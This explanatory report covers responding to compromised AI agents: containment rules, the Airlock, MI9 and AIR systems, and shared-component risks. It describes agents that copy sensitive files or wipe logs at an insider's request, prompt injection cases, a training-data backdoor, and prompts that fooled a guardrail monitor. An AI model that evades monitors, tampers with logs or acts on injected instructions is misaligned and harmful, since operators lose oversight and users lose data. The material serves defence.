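*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, recommends that software stop some AI agents' activity without waiting for a person. Its ten practices are voluntary. An executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official communications.

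The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although they say some practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. They count actions an attacker causes through prompt injection or a backdoor hidden in the model as instructed, so a customer-service agent that issues false refunds because of an injected prompt would fall outside the definition, even if its behaviour looked the same to the monitors as a control incident.

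That matters to companies with deployed agents because a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation designed and deployed its AI reasonably. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk's report gives no deadline.

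The agencies ask organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, and to build systems that enforce those decisions automatically. According to the National Law Review, software should shut down the affected agent's run and pause similar agents while staff investigate whether those agents were involved or had the same control failure. This deals bluntly with hidden footholds by stopping the agents most likely to contain them.

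Stopping early is easier to justify in a test than in a deployed service, because a test usually has no customers waiting and most of the evidence is in records and model files that the organisation controls. In a deployed service, pausing every similar agent at a company could halt customer service, payments and reporting at once. The company might instead stop the agent that raised the alarm and automatically remove the others' ability to spend money or send data outside the company.

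The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. The stopping rule supports this because, if the monitor has failed, the company is unlikely to discover anything by leaving the agent running, while the attacker can still do harm. But in a deployed system, an attacker who can crash a monitor could use an automatic shutdown to take the service offline. A backup monitor or a temporary cut in permissions would make that harder.

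Shutdown does not have to destroy the evidence. The agencies recommend preserving the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), saved intermediate versions, the environment it ran in and the logs, as far as the investigation needs them. The logs should include actions that the controls rejected, because these may show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. They should also have reliable timestamps and be protected against tampering. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them using models from outside the family that caused the incident.

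A company that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to preserve the weights itself. It can record the model version and keep its own logs, but it should agree with the supplier beforehand on what the supplier will save. Participants in the May workshop noted that records of prompts and tool use may contain sensitive information, so keeping everything creates a risk.

Before a restart, the agencies want organisations to revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments from verified versions, and fix or report the weaknesses it exploited. Staff should then test the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown controls. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. The company could send the original malicious message to an isolated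 copy of the customer-service agent and confirm that the message can no longer trigger a refund.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies add the condition that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For any restart, senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the organisation should record the risk it accepted.

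## Containing spread between connected agents

The square-root split does not account for the protection that work on one agent can give another. When a compromise can spread, responders can often prevent more harm by working on the agents it is about to reach than on the agent where it began.

### The firefighter problem

The firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995, is a simple model of this choice from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. A fire starts at one point of a network. Each turn, a firefighter protects one point that is not yet burning, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning point. Once a point is protected or burning, it stays that way. The aim is to save as many points as possible. *Fixed Parameter Tractable Algorithm for Firefighting Problem* (2011) suggests using the model for diseases and computer viruses too.

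Suppose the company in the running example has grown to ten agents, and a turn lasts an hour. The compromised customer-service agent sends its output to the orders and billing agents. Billing feeds payments, refunds and reporting. Orders feeds a planning agent, which feeds three warehouse agents. Each hour the team can secure one agent, and then the compromise spreads one link further.

| First hour | Second hour | Agents compromised in the end |
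|---|---|---|
| Try to recover customer service, and fail | Secure planning | 6 |
| Secure orders | Secure payments | 4 |
| Secure billing | Secure planning | 2 |

The team should start with the billing branch, even though it contains four agents and the orders branch contains five. If left unsecured, billing would pass the compromise to three agents at once, whereas the team can still save most of the orders branch an hour later by securing planning.

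Operators can sometimes reset a compromised agent, so the rule that burning points are lost is too strict here. If the team restored the customer service agent before it passed anything on, no agent would stay compromised. A failed attempt would leave six compromised, so trying to recover that agent first beats the best plan in the table only if the chance of success within the hour is above two-thirds.

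Slowing the spread can be as useful as stopping it. *Making Life More Confusing for Firefighters* (2022) adds firebreaks, which delay the fire's spread along a link. If a human check delayed messages to the orders agent for an hour, the team could secure billing first and orders second, and would lose only customer service.

A team that is slightly too small to keep up with the spread may fail altogether. *Online Firefighting on Grids* (2019) cites a proof by Wang and Moeller about an infinite square grid, where every point has four neighbours. One firefighter a turn can never contain a fire there, but two can contain it within eight turns, with 18 points burnt.

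With ten agents, operators can compare every plan by hand, but larger networks are much harder. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even of trees (networks without loops) in which no point has more than three links. *The Firefighter Problem* (2013) notes that such cases become easy if the fire starts at a point with at most two links. On trees in general, a fast method can come as close to the best plan as the planner likes. On networks with loops, even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee, according to *Firefighting on Trees* (2019). *Complexity of Firefighting on Graphs* (2025) proves that one version in which firefighters can put fires out is also NP-hard on trees.

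Operators can also cut connections between agents instead of protecting individual agents. In *Quantitative Underpinnings of Secure, Graceful Degradation*, Wagner, Fredrikson and Garlan describe a way to choose which connections to cut. For each set of changes the defender has the resources to make, they find the worst possible attack at each level of attacker capability, then weight the results by how likely each level is. In their example, the worst attack on the original network leaves one function working and secure. Cutting one connection disables a function but leaves two working and secure. The method assumes that attackers can use only existing connections.

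### Lending defences to a neighbour

Moving analysts to the agent under attack weakens the agents they leave. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation*, study when this is worthwhile. In their model, the defender first distributes a fixed amount of defence across the points of a network. The attacker then picks a point, and the attack also hits every point within k links of it. The defender can respond by moving part of each point's defence to its direct neighbours. If an attacked point still has less defence than it needs, the defender loses that point's value. The defender aims to minimise the damage from the worst possible attack.

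If k is 0, the attack does not spread, so the neighbours should lend whatever the attacked point needs. If k is 1 or more, the neighbours are under attack too.

Suppose customer service needs six analyst-hours to withstand an attack, payments needs four and reporting needs two, and each has four. Payments could lend two hours to customer service, which would cause no loss if the attack didn't spread. If the attack also reaches payments, the loan prevents a loss of 10 units an hour at customer service but causes a loss of 20 at payments. Reporting should lend the hours instead, because it has two more than it needs. If reporting also needed four hours, the agents would need 14 hours in all and have only 12. Borrowing from reporting would then just move a loss of 10 units an hour from customer service to reporting.

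Bai and colleagues illustrate how much defence spread can require with a network in which one central point is linked to all the others and each point needs one unit of defence. One unit at the centre would protect the whole network if the centre could share its defence without losing it, but if it can only give its defence away, the network needs one unit for every point.

Operators of an AI system can copy some defences, such as a message filter or a list of revoked keys, to every agent without weakening any of them. But moving an analyst from the payments agent to the customer service agent leaves payments less protected. During an attack that spreads, operators should therefore send the defences they can copy to all neighbouring agents at once, and move people only from agents that can spare them.

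Spread also makes the best plan harder to compute. A computer can find it efficiently when attacks don't spread, but when they do, finding the best loans is NP-hard even if the defender knows which point the attacker has chosen. Finding the best initial distribution is NP-hard even if nobody may lend anything, and so is guaranteeing a loss less than twice the minimum. If some plan prevents all loss, a computer can still find one quickly. Otherwise, Bai and colleagues offer a fast approximation. With 12 hours to distribute, it guarantees at most twice the loss of the best plan with six hours.

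They tested the method on six networks of 200 to 1,000 points, with attacks that reached two links away. On a random network, lending reduced the defence needed to prevent all loss from 1,037 units to 587. On a network of American flights it saved only one unit out of 341, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

They also compared plans when the defender had half the total defence the points required. On a network of Twitter users, defending the most valuable points first led to a worst-case loss of 302, compared with 55 for the approximation and 53 for the best plan. On the flight network, where the points' values differed greatly, defending the most valuable points first did better than the approximation. The best plans took between 46 minutes and more than five hours to compute, and the approximations took 4 to 42 minutes. Operators would have to do most of this planning before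 an attack.

In this model the attack travels k links whatever the defender does, so a well-defended point does not shield the points behind it. The model therefore understates the value of defensive work at the edge of a compromise. The firefighter problem captures that value better.

### How compromise passes between AI agents

AI agents can spread a compromise by doing their ordinary work. An agent that has read false data or planted instructions in a message, a shared file or its memory may pass them on in its output, even if every agent stays within its permissions.

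The harm can also grow as it spreads. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that the same text may be harmless in a single prompt, unsafe in persistent memory and critical once an agent has turned it into a rule for its work. At each step the text may last longer, affect more tasks or gain more authority. Responders therefore have to trace the text as well as the agents, since a file can remain after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

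*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured how far bad data spreads before anyone responds. In one test, a planning agent gave a device schedule with a corrupted entry to an assistant that answered users' questions and controlled a desk lamp. A separate automation agent never read the schedule. In a typical run, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the bad data had affected 15 of 81 tasks, and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. If nobody intervened, it sent another 13, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert.

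In seven other workflows, late alerts typically came when the bad data had reached about half of the tasks it would eventually reach. By then, agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that responders could still prevent, so cancelling the actions already waiting would have missed the other 75.

The researchers then tested language models in a smart home with four rooms, where agents prepared meetings from a shared calendar. They corrupted one booking, and the agent that read it accepted it in every run, across six combinations of models. In runs with a Qwen model where the top-level planner read the corrupted booking, at least six other agents worked from the wrong plan.

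These experiments show how readily agents trust each other's data. They do not measure how fast a human attacker could spread a compromise, because the researchers planted fixed errors instead of letting an attacker adapt. Zhan and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026, including Xie and colleagues' *From Spark to Fire*, as evidence that errors spread quickly between agents.

### Stopping one agent or stopping everything

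Stopping the agent that raised the alarm can come too late to contain the spread. In the lamp test, when operators blocked the faulty schedule before the assistant had read it, no wrong command went out and the assistant answered all 45 later requests correctly. Once the assistant had read the schedule, blocking it prevented none of the 13 remaining wrong commands. Cutting the planner's future links to other agents prevented only two.

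Operators could instead block every device command. That protected the lamp but also stopped all ten commands from the automation agent, which had never received the bad schedule.

Existing software for running agents offers much the same choice. With A2A, a Google system for linking agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all later harm in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented it in all 42 but lost all the healthy work that was at risk. LangGraph, another such system, can rerun a workflow from a point before the fault. This prevented later harm in all 18 runs tested, but it kept only 16 percent of the healthy work without redoing it and repeated 25 external actions. If one of those actions were a payment, repeating it could cause a loss.

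### How Airlock chooses what to stop

With Airlock, Zhan and colleagues try to stop only what the bad data has reached. Each computer runs a control program that handles all the agents' messages, shared data and external actions. Agents never hold the keys to outside devices, and an agent that delegates a task cannot pass on permissions it lacks.

The control programs record what each agent reads and writes, and a central coordinator combines the records into a map. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the map forward from that output. It marks a task as affected if the task used the faulty output or used something from a task that was already affected. It does not assume that every agent with access to the output read it.

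By default, Airlock then quarantines the affected work by pausing the tasks, blocking their external actions and holding the files they have produced. The rest of the system keeps running.

A more selective setting looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that separates the affected work from the actions operators want to protect. In the lamp test, it withdrew the assistant's permission to control devices and let it keep answering users. Restrictions that would arrive too late do not count. Airlock uses a restriction in its plan only if

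t + β + L < d,

where t is the current time, β is 50 milliseconds for planning, L is the expected delay in reaching the computer concerned (400 milliseconds by default), and d is the earliest time at which the harmful action could happen.

Finding the least disruptive set of restrictions is NP-hard in general, but Airlock's restrictions are usually nested. For example, pausing an agent includes blocking its external actions, which includes withdrawing any one permission. This lets a standard algorithm find the exact answer in well under a millisecond.

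The agents keep working during these calculations, so the bad data may spread further before the restrictions take effect. Airlock therefore adds temporary holds if the first restrictions might come too late. It lifts the holds it no longer needs only after every computer has confirmed the restrictions and the coordinator has caught up with the records. Zhan and colleagues prove that no affected task can carry out a protected action after that point, provided the alert correctly identified the source and every action passes through the control programs.

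### What the Airlock tests found

The researchers ran 1,832 tests on a small network of computers, 161 in the smart home and 24,266 in simulation. In most of the network tests, scripted workers followed fixed plans with planted faults, and every response started from the same correct alert. The table compares the responses in 54 of these tests.

| Response | Runs without later harm | Typical share of healthy work kept |
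|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the flagged agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the flagged agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Hold only affected files and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Airlock, quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective setting | 54 | 100% |

Both settings also prevented all later wrong lamp commands and announcements in the smart home. Quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the selective setting let the assistant answer five of them correctly. The researchers checked the lamps' own history and found that none of the 704 commands Airlock had held reached a lamp.

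Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing. A simpler version that held the affected files and actions, without pausing any agent or searching for the least disruptive restrictions, prevented later harm in all 54 runs and kept 94 percent of the healthy work. The researchers had predicted that the selective setting would contain the spread in more runs than this version when affected agents also took unplanned actions, but both succeeded in all 12 of those runs.

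In the paper's headline result, the selective setting kept 46 percentage points more healthy work than quarantine, but this comes from ten pairs of runs of one workflow with the fastest spread. Across 48 ordinary pairs, the difference was about four points, which could easily be due to chance. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spread, the selective setting prevented later harm slightly more often than quarantine but kept slightly less of the healthy work. Quarantine is a sensible default because it is simpler and needs fewer than half as many control messages.

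The selective setting also protects only what operators list. In the lamp test, they had not listed the assistant's replies, so the assistant kept answering from the bad schedule and gave no correct answers after the late alert. The company in the running example would have to protect both refunds and promises about refunds, because false promises could be as damaging as false refunds.

Airlock depends on an alert that names the right source. In 36 runs, the researchers gave it only a symptom, such as a bad result further down the chain, and had it start from its first guess. It ranked the true source second every time. Starting from the first guess still worked in 27 runs because the harm lay downstream of the symptom. All nine failures came in a workflow where a corrupted plan had also reached other branches.

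System size is a more serious problem. With 63 agents, the central coordinator fell up to about two minutes behind the records. None of the 22 runs reached confirmed containment, and only one avoided later harm. Airlock correctly kept its restrictions in place when it could not confirm that they were sufficient, but it could not stop actions it had not yet detected. The researchers put the current limit at about ten agents on three computers. Within that limit, total running times stayed within 8.5 percent of A2A's.

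The design does not cover an attacker who deliberately targets or evades the controls. Airlock also cannot undo actions that have already happened or clean an agent's memory. Chen and colleagues find little evidence on this kind of repair in the research they survey. They note that a recovery has to deal with every place where the bad data might become active again, whereas one successful route is enough to prove an attack.

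Airlock records which data an agent has read, but it cannot detect whether the data influenced the agent. In a trial with three coding agents, it marked 11 of 22 messages on a shared board as affected because of three outdated entries. An agent that reads a bad file to repair it also becomes suspect, so a person still has to decide when to clear the agent.

### Restricting an agent by degrees

Pausing an agent can itself cause harm. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trading agent that operators shut down halfway through a transaction, leaving the firm exposed to losses. The paper's framework has four levels of containment. The first adds monitoring and human checks. The second lets the agent finish its current task but not plan new ones. The third removes some of its tools or makes them read-only. The fourth isolates the agent and simulates its tools' responses,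 so operators can observe it while it cannot affect anything outside.

If the agent has created other agents to help it, MI9 can withdraw their permissions too. Otherwise, the restricted agent could have a helper do what it is no longer allowed to do.

The evidence for MI9 is mostly about detection. In 1,033 scenarios, it detected 99.8 percent of violations but blocked only 58 percent of attempts. A language model wrote the scenarios and another judged the results, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the four levels would work during a real attack.

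### Building the response into the agent

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) have the agent handle its own incidents. Developers write rules in plain language, each specifying which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to respond. After the agent uses that tool, it inspects its environment and recent actions. If it finds an incident, it stops the harm, repairs what it can and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

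In one example, a coding agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The check finds the copy, and the agent deletes it and looks for others. The new rule then blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on coding, simulated household and web-browsing tasks. They counted only the tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

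| Type of agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that allowed repair |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browsing | 47 | 44 | 43 |

These rates are high, but the damage was irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, such as posting sensitive files online or deleting them. In those categories, AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. For actions like these, operators need a control that works before the action happens, as Airlock's does.

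Without written repair instructions, the share of incidents repaired fell from 92 to 81 percent for household agents and from 98 to 77 percent for browsing agents. Repairs also took about a third longer. With the new rules, incidents fell over three rounds from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent. Each round used the same tasks, so this is better evidence that the rules prevent repeats than that they stop new kinds of incident. When GPT-5 wrote the original rules, detection fell to 85 percent for coding agents, and some rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

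AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browsing tasks. The browsing result is weak evidence, because the agent completed only eight of the 35. The checks made safe tasks take about 40 percent longer.

AIR is also slow compared with the spread that Zhan and colleagues measured. For the coding agent, detecting an incident took about seven seconds and repairing it another ten or eleven. In the lamp test, the next wrong command came less than eight seconds after the alert. Xiao and colleagues tested only single agents, so no other agent could read the output in the meantime. In a connected system, operators would need to hold an agent's output until the agent had checked and repaired its work.

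The larger problem is that AIR relies on the agent's own judgement. This is reasonable if the agent has made a mistake and can recognise it, but an agent under an attacker's control may not report or repair the harm it is doing. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. If an agent is compromised, operators should use an outside check even when the agent is confident, and should also keep the power to restrict the agent outside its control.

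## How shared components change the choice

Two agents that never exchange a message can be compromised by the same attack if both depend on the same component. In the running example, the customer-service, payments and reporting agents share a model, a memory store and a credential service. If the attacker reached the customer-service agent through one of these, repairing that agent or cutting its links would leave the other two exposed. The analysts might do more good by repairing the shared component before the compromised agent.

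### Common-cause compromise

A common-cause compromise occurs when an attacker compromises several subsystems through one weakness in a shared component. Suppose each of the three agents has a 20 percent chance of being compromised in a given month. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all three agents in the same month is 0.8 percent. If every compromise comes through a component that exposes all three at once, the chance is 20 percent. The company can expect an average of 0.6 compromised agents a month in either case. But in the second case, a successful attack leaves no clean agent to take over urgent work, and the 12 analyst-hours have to cover three repairs at once.

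A shared mistake can have the same effect without an attacker. Parnes, co-founder of a security company, describes one from tests that the AI developer Anthropic ran in 2026. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Replacing one misbehaving model would not have fixed the mistake for the others.

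In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of failures that have a common cause. Operators under attack need a similar number, β, which is the probability that the compromise they have found came through a shared component that also exposes the other agents.

### When to repair the shared component first

Suppose the company has one team, which can either clean the customer-service agent or repair the shared component. Cleaning the agent ends its misuse and saves 10 units an hour. Repairing the component does nothing for the customer-service agent, which the attacker already controls, but it protects payments and reporting. Those two would together lose 30 units an hour if the component is at fault, so the expected saving is 30β. The team should repair the component if

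30β > 10, which gives β > 10/30, or about 33 percent.

In general, the threshold is the loss at the compromised agent divided by the combined loss at all the others. If a company has n agents of equal value, the threshold is 1 / (n − 1).

| Number of equally valuable agents | Repair the shared component first if β is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 50 | 2% |

Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance during an attack. So a company with 50 agents should usually start with the shared component unless it has good evidence that the component is sound.

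The rule assumes that both jobs take equally long and always succeed, that repairing the component interrupts no service, and that a faulty component exposes every other agent immediately. The next table shows how the threshold in the running example moves when one of these assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | Threshold for β |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The company has already contained the customer-service agent, which now loses 2.5 units an hour | 8% |
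| The attacker can retake the cleaned agent through the faulty component | 25% |
| The attacker can retake it, and repairing the component would also free it | 20% |
| The attacker has only a 50 percent chance of using the fault against the other agents | 67% |
| Repairing the component takes twice as long as cleaning the agent | 67% |
| Repairing it takes three times as long or more | Clean the agent first |

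The last two rows apply when the team will do both jobs and only has to choose the order. The agent that waits keeps losing money during the first job, so a long repair should usually come second.

Containment makes the largest difference, because it leaves little to save at the customer-service agent.

Operators can also improve their estimate of β, because inspecting one agent gives them information about all the others. Suppose the company starts with a β of 20 percent, and that a quick check of the payments agent would find signs of the same attack 60 percent of the time if the shared component is at fault and 5 percent of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, finding signs raises β to 75 percent, and finding none lowers it to about 10 percent.

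Without the check, the company would clean the customer-service agent and save 10 units an hour. The check finds a sign 16 percent of the time, and the company can then save 22.5 units an hour by repairing the component instead. On average, the check is worth 2 units for each hour the attack would last. It is worth less if the attacker can plant a false sign at payments to make the company shut down a working component.

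### What each component exposes

The main shared components differ in where operators have to act and what stops working when they do.

| Shared component | Where containment has to act | What operators lose by shutting it down |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The choice of model for every agent that uses it | All those agents, unless a second model is ready |
| System prompt | The stored text and the right to edit it | Very little, if an earlier version exists |
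| Memory or retrieval store | The poisoned entries and the right to add more | Work that needs past records |
| Credential | The service that issues or accepts it | Every agent that uses it |
| Orchestrator | Its server and the jobs waiting there | All the workflows it runs |
| Tool server | The agents' permission to call it | One function in many agents |
| Computing hardware | The machine and all the keys stored on it | Every agent on the machine |
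| Monitor | The permissions of the agents it watches | No service, but the agents run unwatched |

### Model weights and system prompts

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language model they run on. An injected message that fools the customer-service agent will probably fool other agents on the same model if it reaches them.

A weakness can also be present before a company installs the model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This backdoor only made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the experiment does not show that more harmful behaviour would be as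 easy to plant. But every agent running on a model with a backdoor would share it, and inspecting the agents' own code would not reveal it.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions for how a model should behave. One edit to a shared prompt changes every conversation that uses it. In May 2025, the AI company xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI reported that somebody had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation.

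Operators can restore an earlier prompt within minutes, but they can't retrain a model during an attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests immediately replacing a tampered model with another version or a different model. That works only if the company has already tested its agents on the replacement, because an untested model may handle refunds badly for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Shared weights make a compromised agent easier to replace, but they also give the replacement the same weakness. If the agent is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between tasks, operators lose almost nothing when they delete it and start another copy. But if a restart takes five minutes and the attacker needs ten to repeat the attack, they have a clean agent for at most ten minutes in every 15. Operators should restart the agent only if they also make another change, such as filtering the messages that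 carried the attack.

A weakness that all the agents share may be harder to exploit in some of them. Suppose the attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting a working message to the payments agent, which reads some customers' text, and a 10 percent chance of getting one to the reporting agent, which reads only internal records. The expected loss at the two agents is then 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 11 units an hour instead of 30, and the threshold for β rises from 33 to 91 percent. Even if the company were certain that the model was at fault, it would gain almost as much by cleaning the customer-service agent as by working on the model.

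### Memory and retrieval stores

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email and send private data to the attacker, even if the user hadn't clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

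Restarting the assistant would not have removed the email. When several agents share a store, they may also read the same planted entry days apart, so each infection will look like a separate incident. Analysts who treat the infections as unrelated will keep cleaning agents and underestimate β.

To contain a problem in a retrieval store, operators need to be able to isolate the specific entries involved. Japan's AI Safety Institute gives the example of a store that contains personal information by mistake. If operators cannot find and isolate the files or tables concerned, they may have to shut down the entire system. The same applies to poisoned entries, which would be much easier to find with a record of who wrote each entry and when.

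Without such a record, the company could return to an older copy of the store. Suppose it keeps nightly copies and the poison entered on one of the last 16 nights. Analysts can find the first poisoned copy in four tests by testing the middle copy and halving the remaining range each time. They need a test that reliably reveals the poison, such as replaying the customer's request on an isolated agent. If the company restores the last clean copy, it loses everything its agents legitimately recorded afterward, unless it can check those entries and add them back.

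Making the store read-only costs much less and stops new poison from entering. It doesn't stop agents from reading what is already there.

### Credentials

Unlike a weak model, a stolen key can be used against the other agents without any further trick. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of Drift's customers. A customer that had switched off its chat window would still have been exposed, because the tokens worked without it. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke the tokens to end the attackers' access.

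Traditional networks have the same weakness. In the exercise Bennet describes, CISA's team went unnoticed and gained privileges over the whole domain, the group of machines controlled through one set of accounts.

Sharing a key among agents increases both the loss from revoking it and the potential loss from leaving it active. Suppose the company loses 4 units for each hour an agent is out of service, and replacing a key takes half an hour. The company would lose 6 units by replacing a key that all three agents use, but 2 by replacing one that only customer service uses. A thief could cause 40 units of loss an hour with the shared key and 10 with the separate one.

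If replacement prevents an hour of misuse, the company should replace the shared key when theft is more than 15 percent likely, and the separate key when it is more than 20 percent likely. Sharing lowers this threshold only slightly because it triples the cost of a false alarm and quadruples the cost of a missed theft.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from a trusted register. They also recommend replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when a job ends. A company that did this could cut off one agent by deleting its entry from the register, and many stolen keys would expire before anyone noticed the theft.

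Separate keys do not help if other agents accept the compromised agent's output without checking it. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent's legitimate access. A company that ranked subsystems by their direct value would probably have defended the tool last.

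### Orchestrators and tool servers

An attacker who controls the orchestrator can misuse agents without compromising any of them. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building and running agent workflows, to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. The flaw let anyone who could reach an unpatched Langflow server run code on it without logging in.

Cleaning the agents behind such a server achieves nothing while the attacker can still send them new jobs. For a compromised orchestrator, β is effectively 1, and the company should repair it first unless that would take far longer than cleaning the agent. The company also has to check the waiting jobs, because a rebuilt orchestrator may load them and continue the attacker's work.

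Shutting down the orchestrator stops every workflow it runs. The company can reduce that loss if some agents can do simple work without the orchestrator. For instance, the customer-service agent might still answer questions from a fixed list while staff handle refunds by hand.

A compromised tool server usually affects one function in many agents. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an update to postmark-mcp, a small program that let AI agents send email, secretly copied every message to its developer's address. The agents that used it still worked normally, and nobody had tampered with their models or prompts. Operators could contain the leak by withdrawing the agents' permission to use the tool. They would lose automated email, but the agents' other functions would keep running. They would also have to replace any passwords or keys sent in those emails.

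The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend limiting agents to an approved list of tools and specific versions. Such a list would have kept out the harmful update until somebody checked it. They add that some tools and agents load new software packages while they run, so a list that names only the tools can miss harmful code in those packages.

### Computing hardware

Operators often run several agents on one machine and rely on software to keep them apart. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that lets isolated programs use a machine's graphics processors. The flaw allowed an attacker who could run one such program to break out of its isolation and take control of the machine. On a shared cloud service, that could expose other customers' data and models.

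After such an escape, the company cannot trust any agent on the machine or the logs stored there. It has to move all the agents to a clean spare machine and replace every key that the old one held. Moving only the agent that raised the alarm would give the attacker time to copy the rest. If the company has no spare machine, abandoning the compromised one means losing all three services until it gets another.

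Operators can reduce this loss beforehand by putting agents with valuable permissions on separate machines. Payments would then continue if the customer service machine were lost, although the company would pay for two machines that might each stand idle for much of the day. The National Law Review notes that the October 2026 practices recommend single-use infrastructure, which operators discard after one job. An attacker who takes over such a machine has less time to use it, and operators have little reason to hesitate before switching it off.

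### Monitors that fail together

A faulty monitor causes no direct loss, but operators take a lack of alerts as evidence that the agents are safe. When the monitor uses the same model as the agent it checks, a message that works against one may also work against the other.

The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in October 2025 on OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of tools in which one language model checks the text going into and out of another. HiddenLayer wrote prompts that lowered the checking model's confidence that they were malicious, so harmful text passed. HiddenLayer sells competing security products, but the weakness follows from the design, because the checker has to read the attacker's text.

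Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions did not test attack detection, so the figure does not measure how often two monitors would miss the same intrusion.

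The effect on the company's estimates can be large. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of being compromised. Two monitors check it, and each catches 90 percent of compromises and raises false alarms on 10 percent of healthy agents. Suppose also that neither monitor raises an alarm.

| Relationship between the monitors | Probability that the agent is compromised |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 1.2% |
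| The second misses half of the compromises that the first misses | 5.8% |
| They always agree | 10% |
| One message silences both, and neither would have sounded for a healthy agent | 50% |

The second row assumes their false alarms are still independent. A company that treated two copies of one monitor as independent would believe the agent was about eight times safer than it is, and might then leave it without analysts.

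The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want independent monitors to check agents' reports against the system's logs, and redundant agents to validate each other's output. If the redundant agents share a model, their agreement is weak evidence, because an attack that fools one may fool the others. A simple rule, such as a limit on the number of refunds an hour, catches fewer kinds of attack than a language model, but injected text can't override it.

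The logs need protection too. The agencies describe a hypothetical update agent with permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. When an insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both. The agencies advise operators to keep agents in environments that prevent them from writing to the logs.

Parnes prefers logs kept by the systems an agent acts on. The payment service, for example, records every transfer made with the agent's key, whatever the agent reports. He criticises the October 2026 practices because the monitoring layers they name do not include identities and access tokens. His company has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring, but his argument for these logs is sound because an attacker inside the agent cannot easily change another organisation's records. The logs record actions only after they happen, so they are better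 for estimating β than for stopping the first theft.

NIST, NSA and CISA include validating and securing monitors among their ten practices, and The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the monitors in tests. These tests should include a message that attacks the agent and its monitor together, because both could pass separate tests and still fail a combined attack.

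### Why isolating one machine may fail

After an intrusion, security teams commonly cut the affected computer off from the network. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* explains that this stops the attacker from sending commands to the computer or using it to reach other computers. It adds that automated actions that do not need live contact with the attacker may continue.

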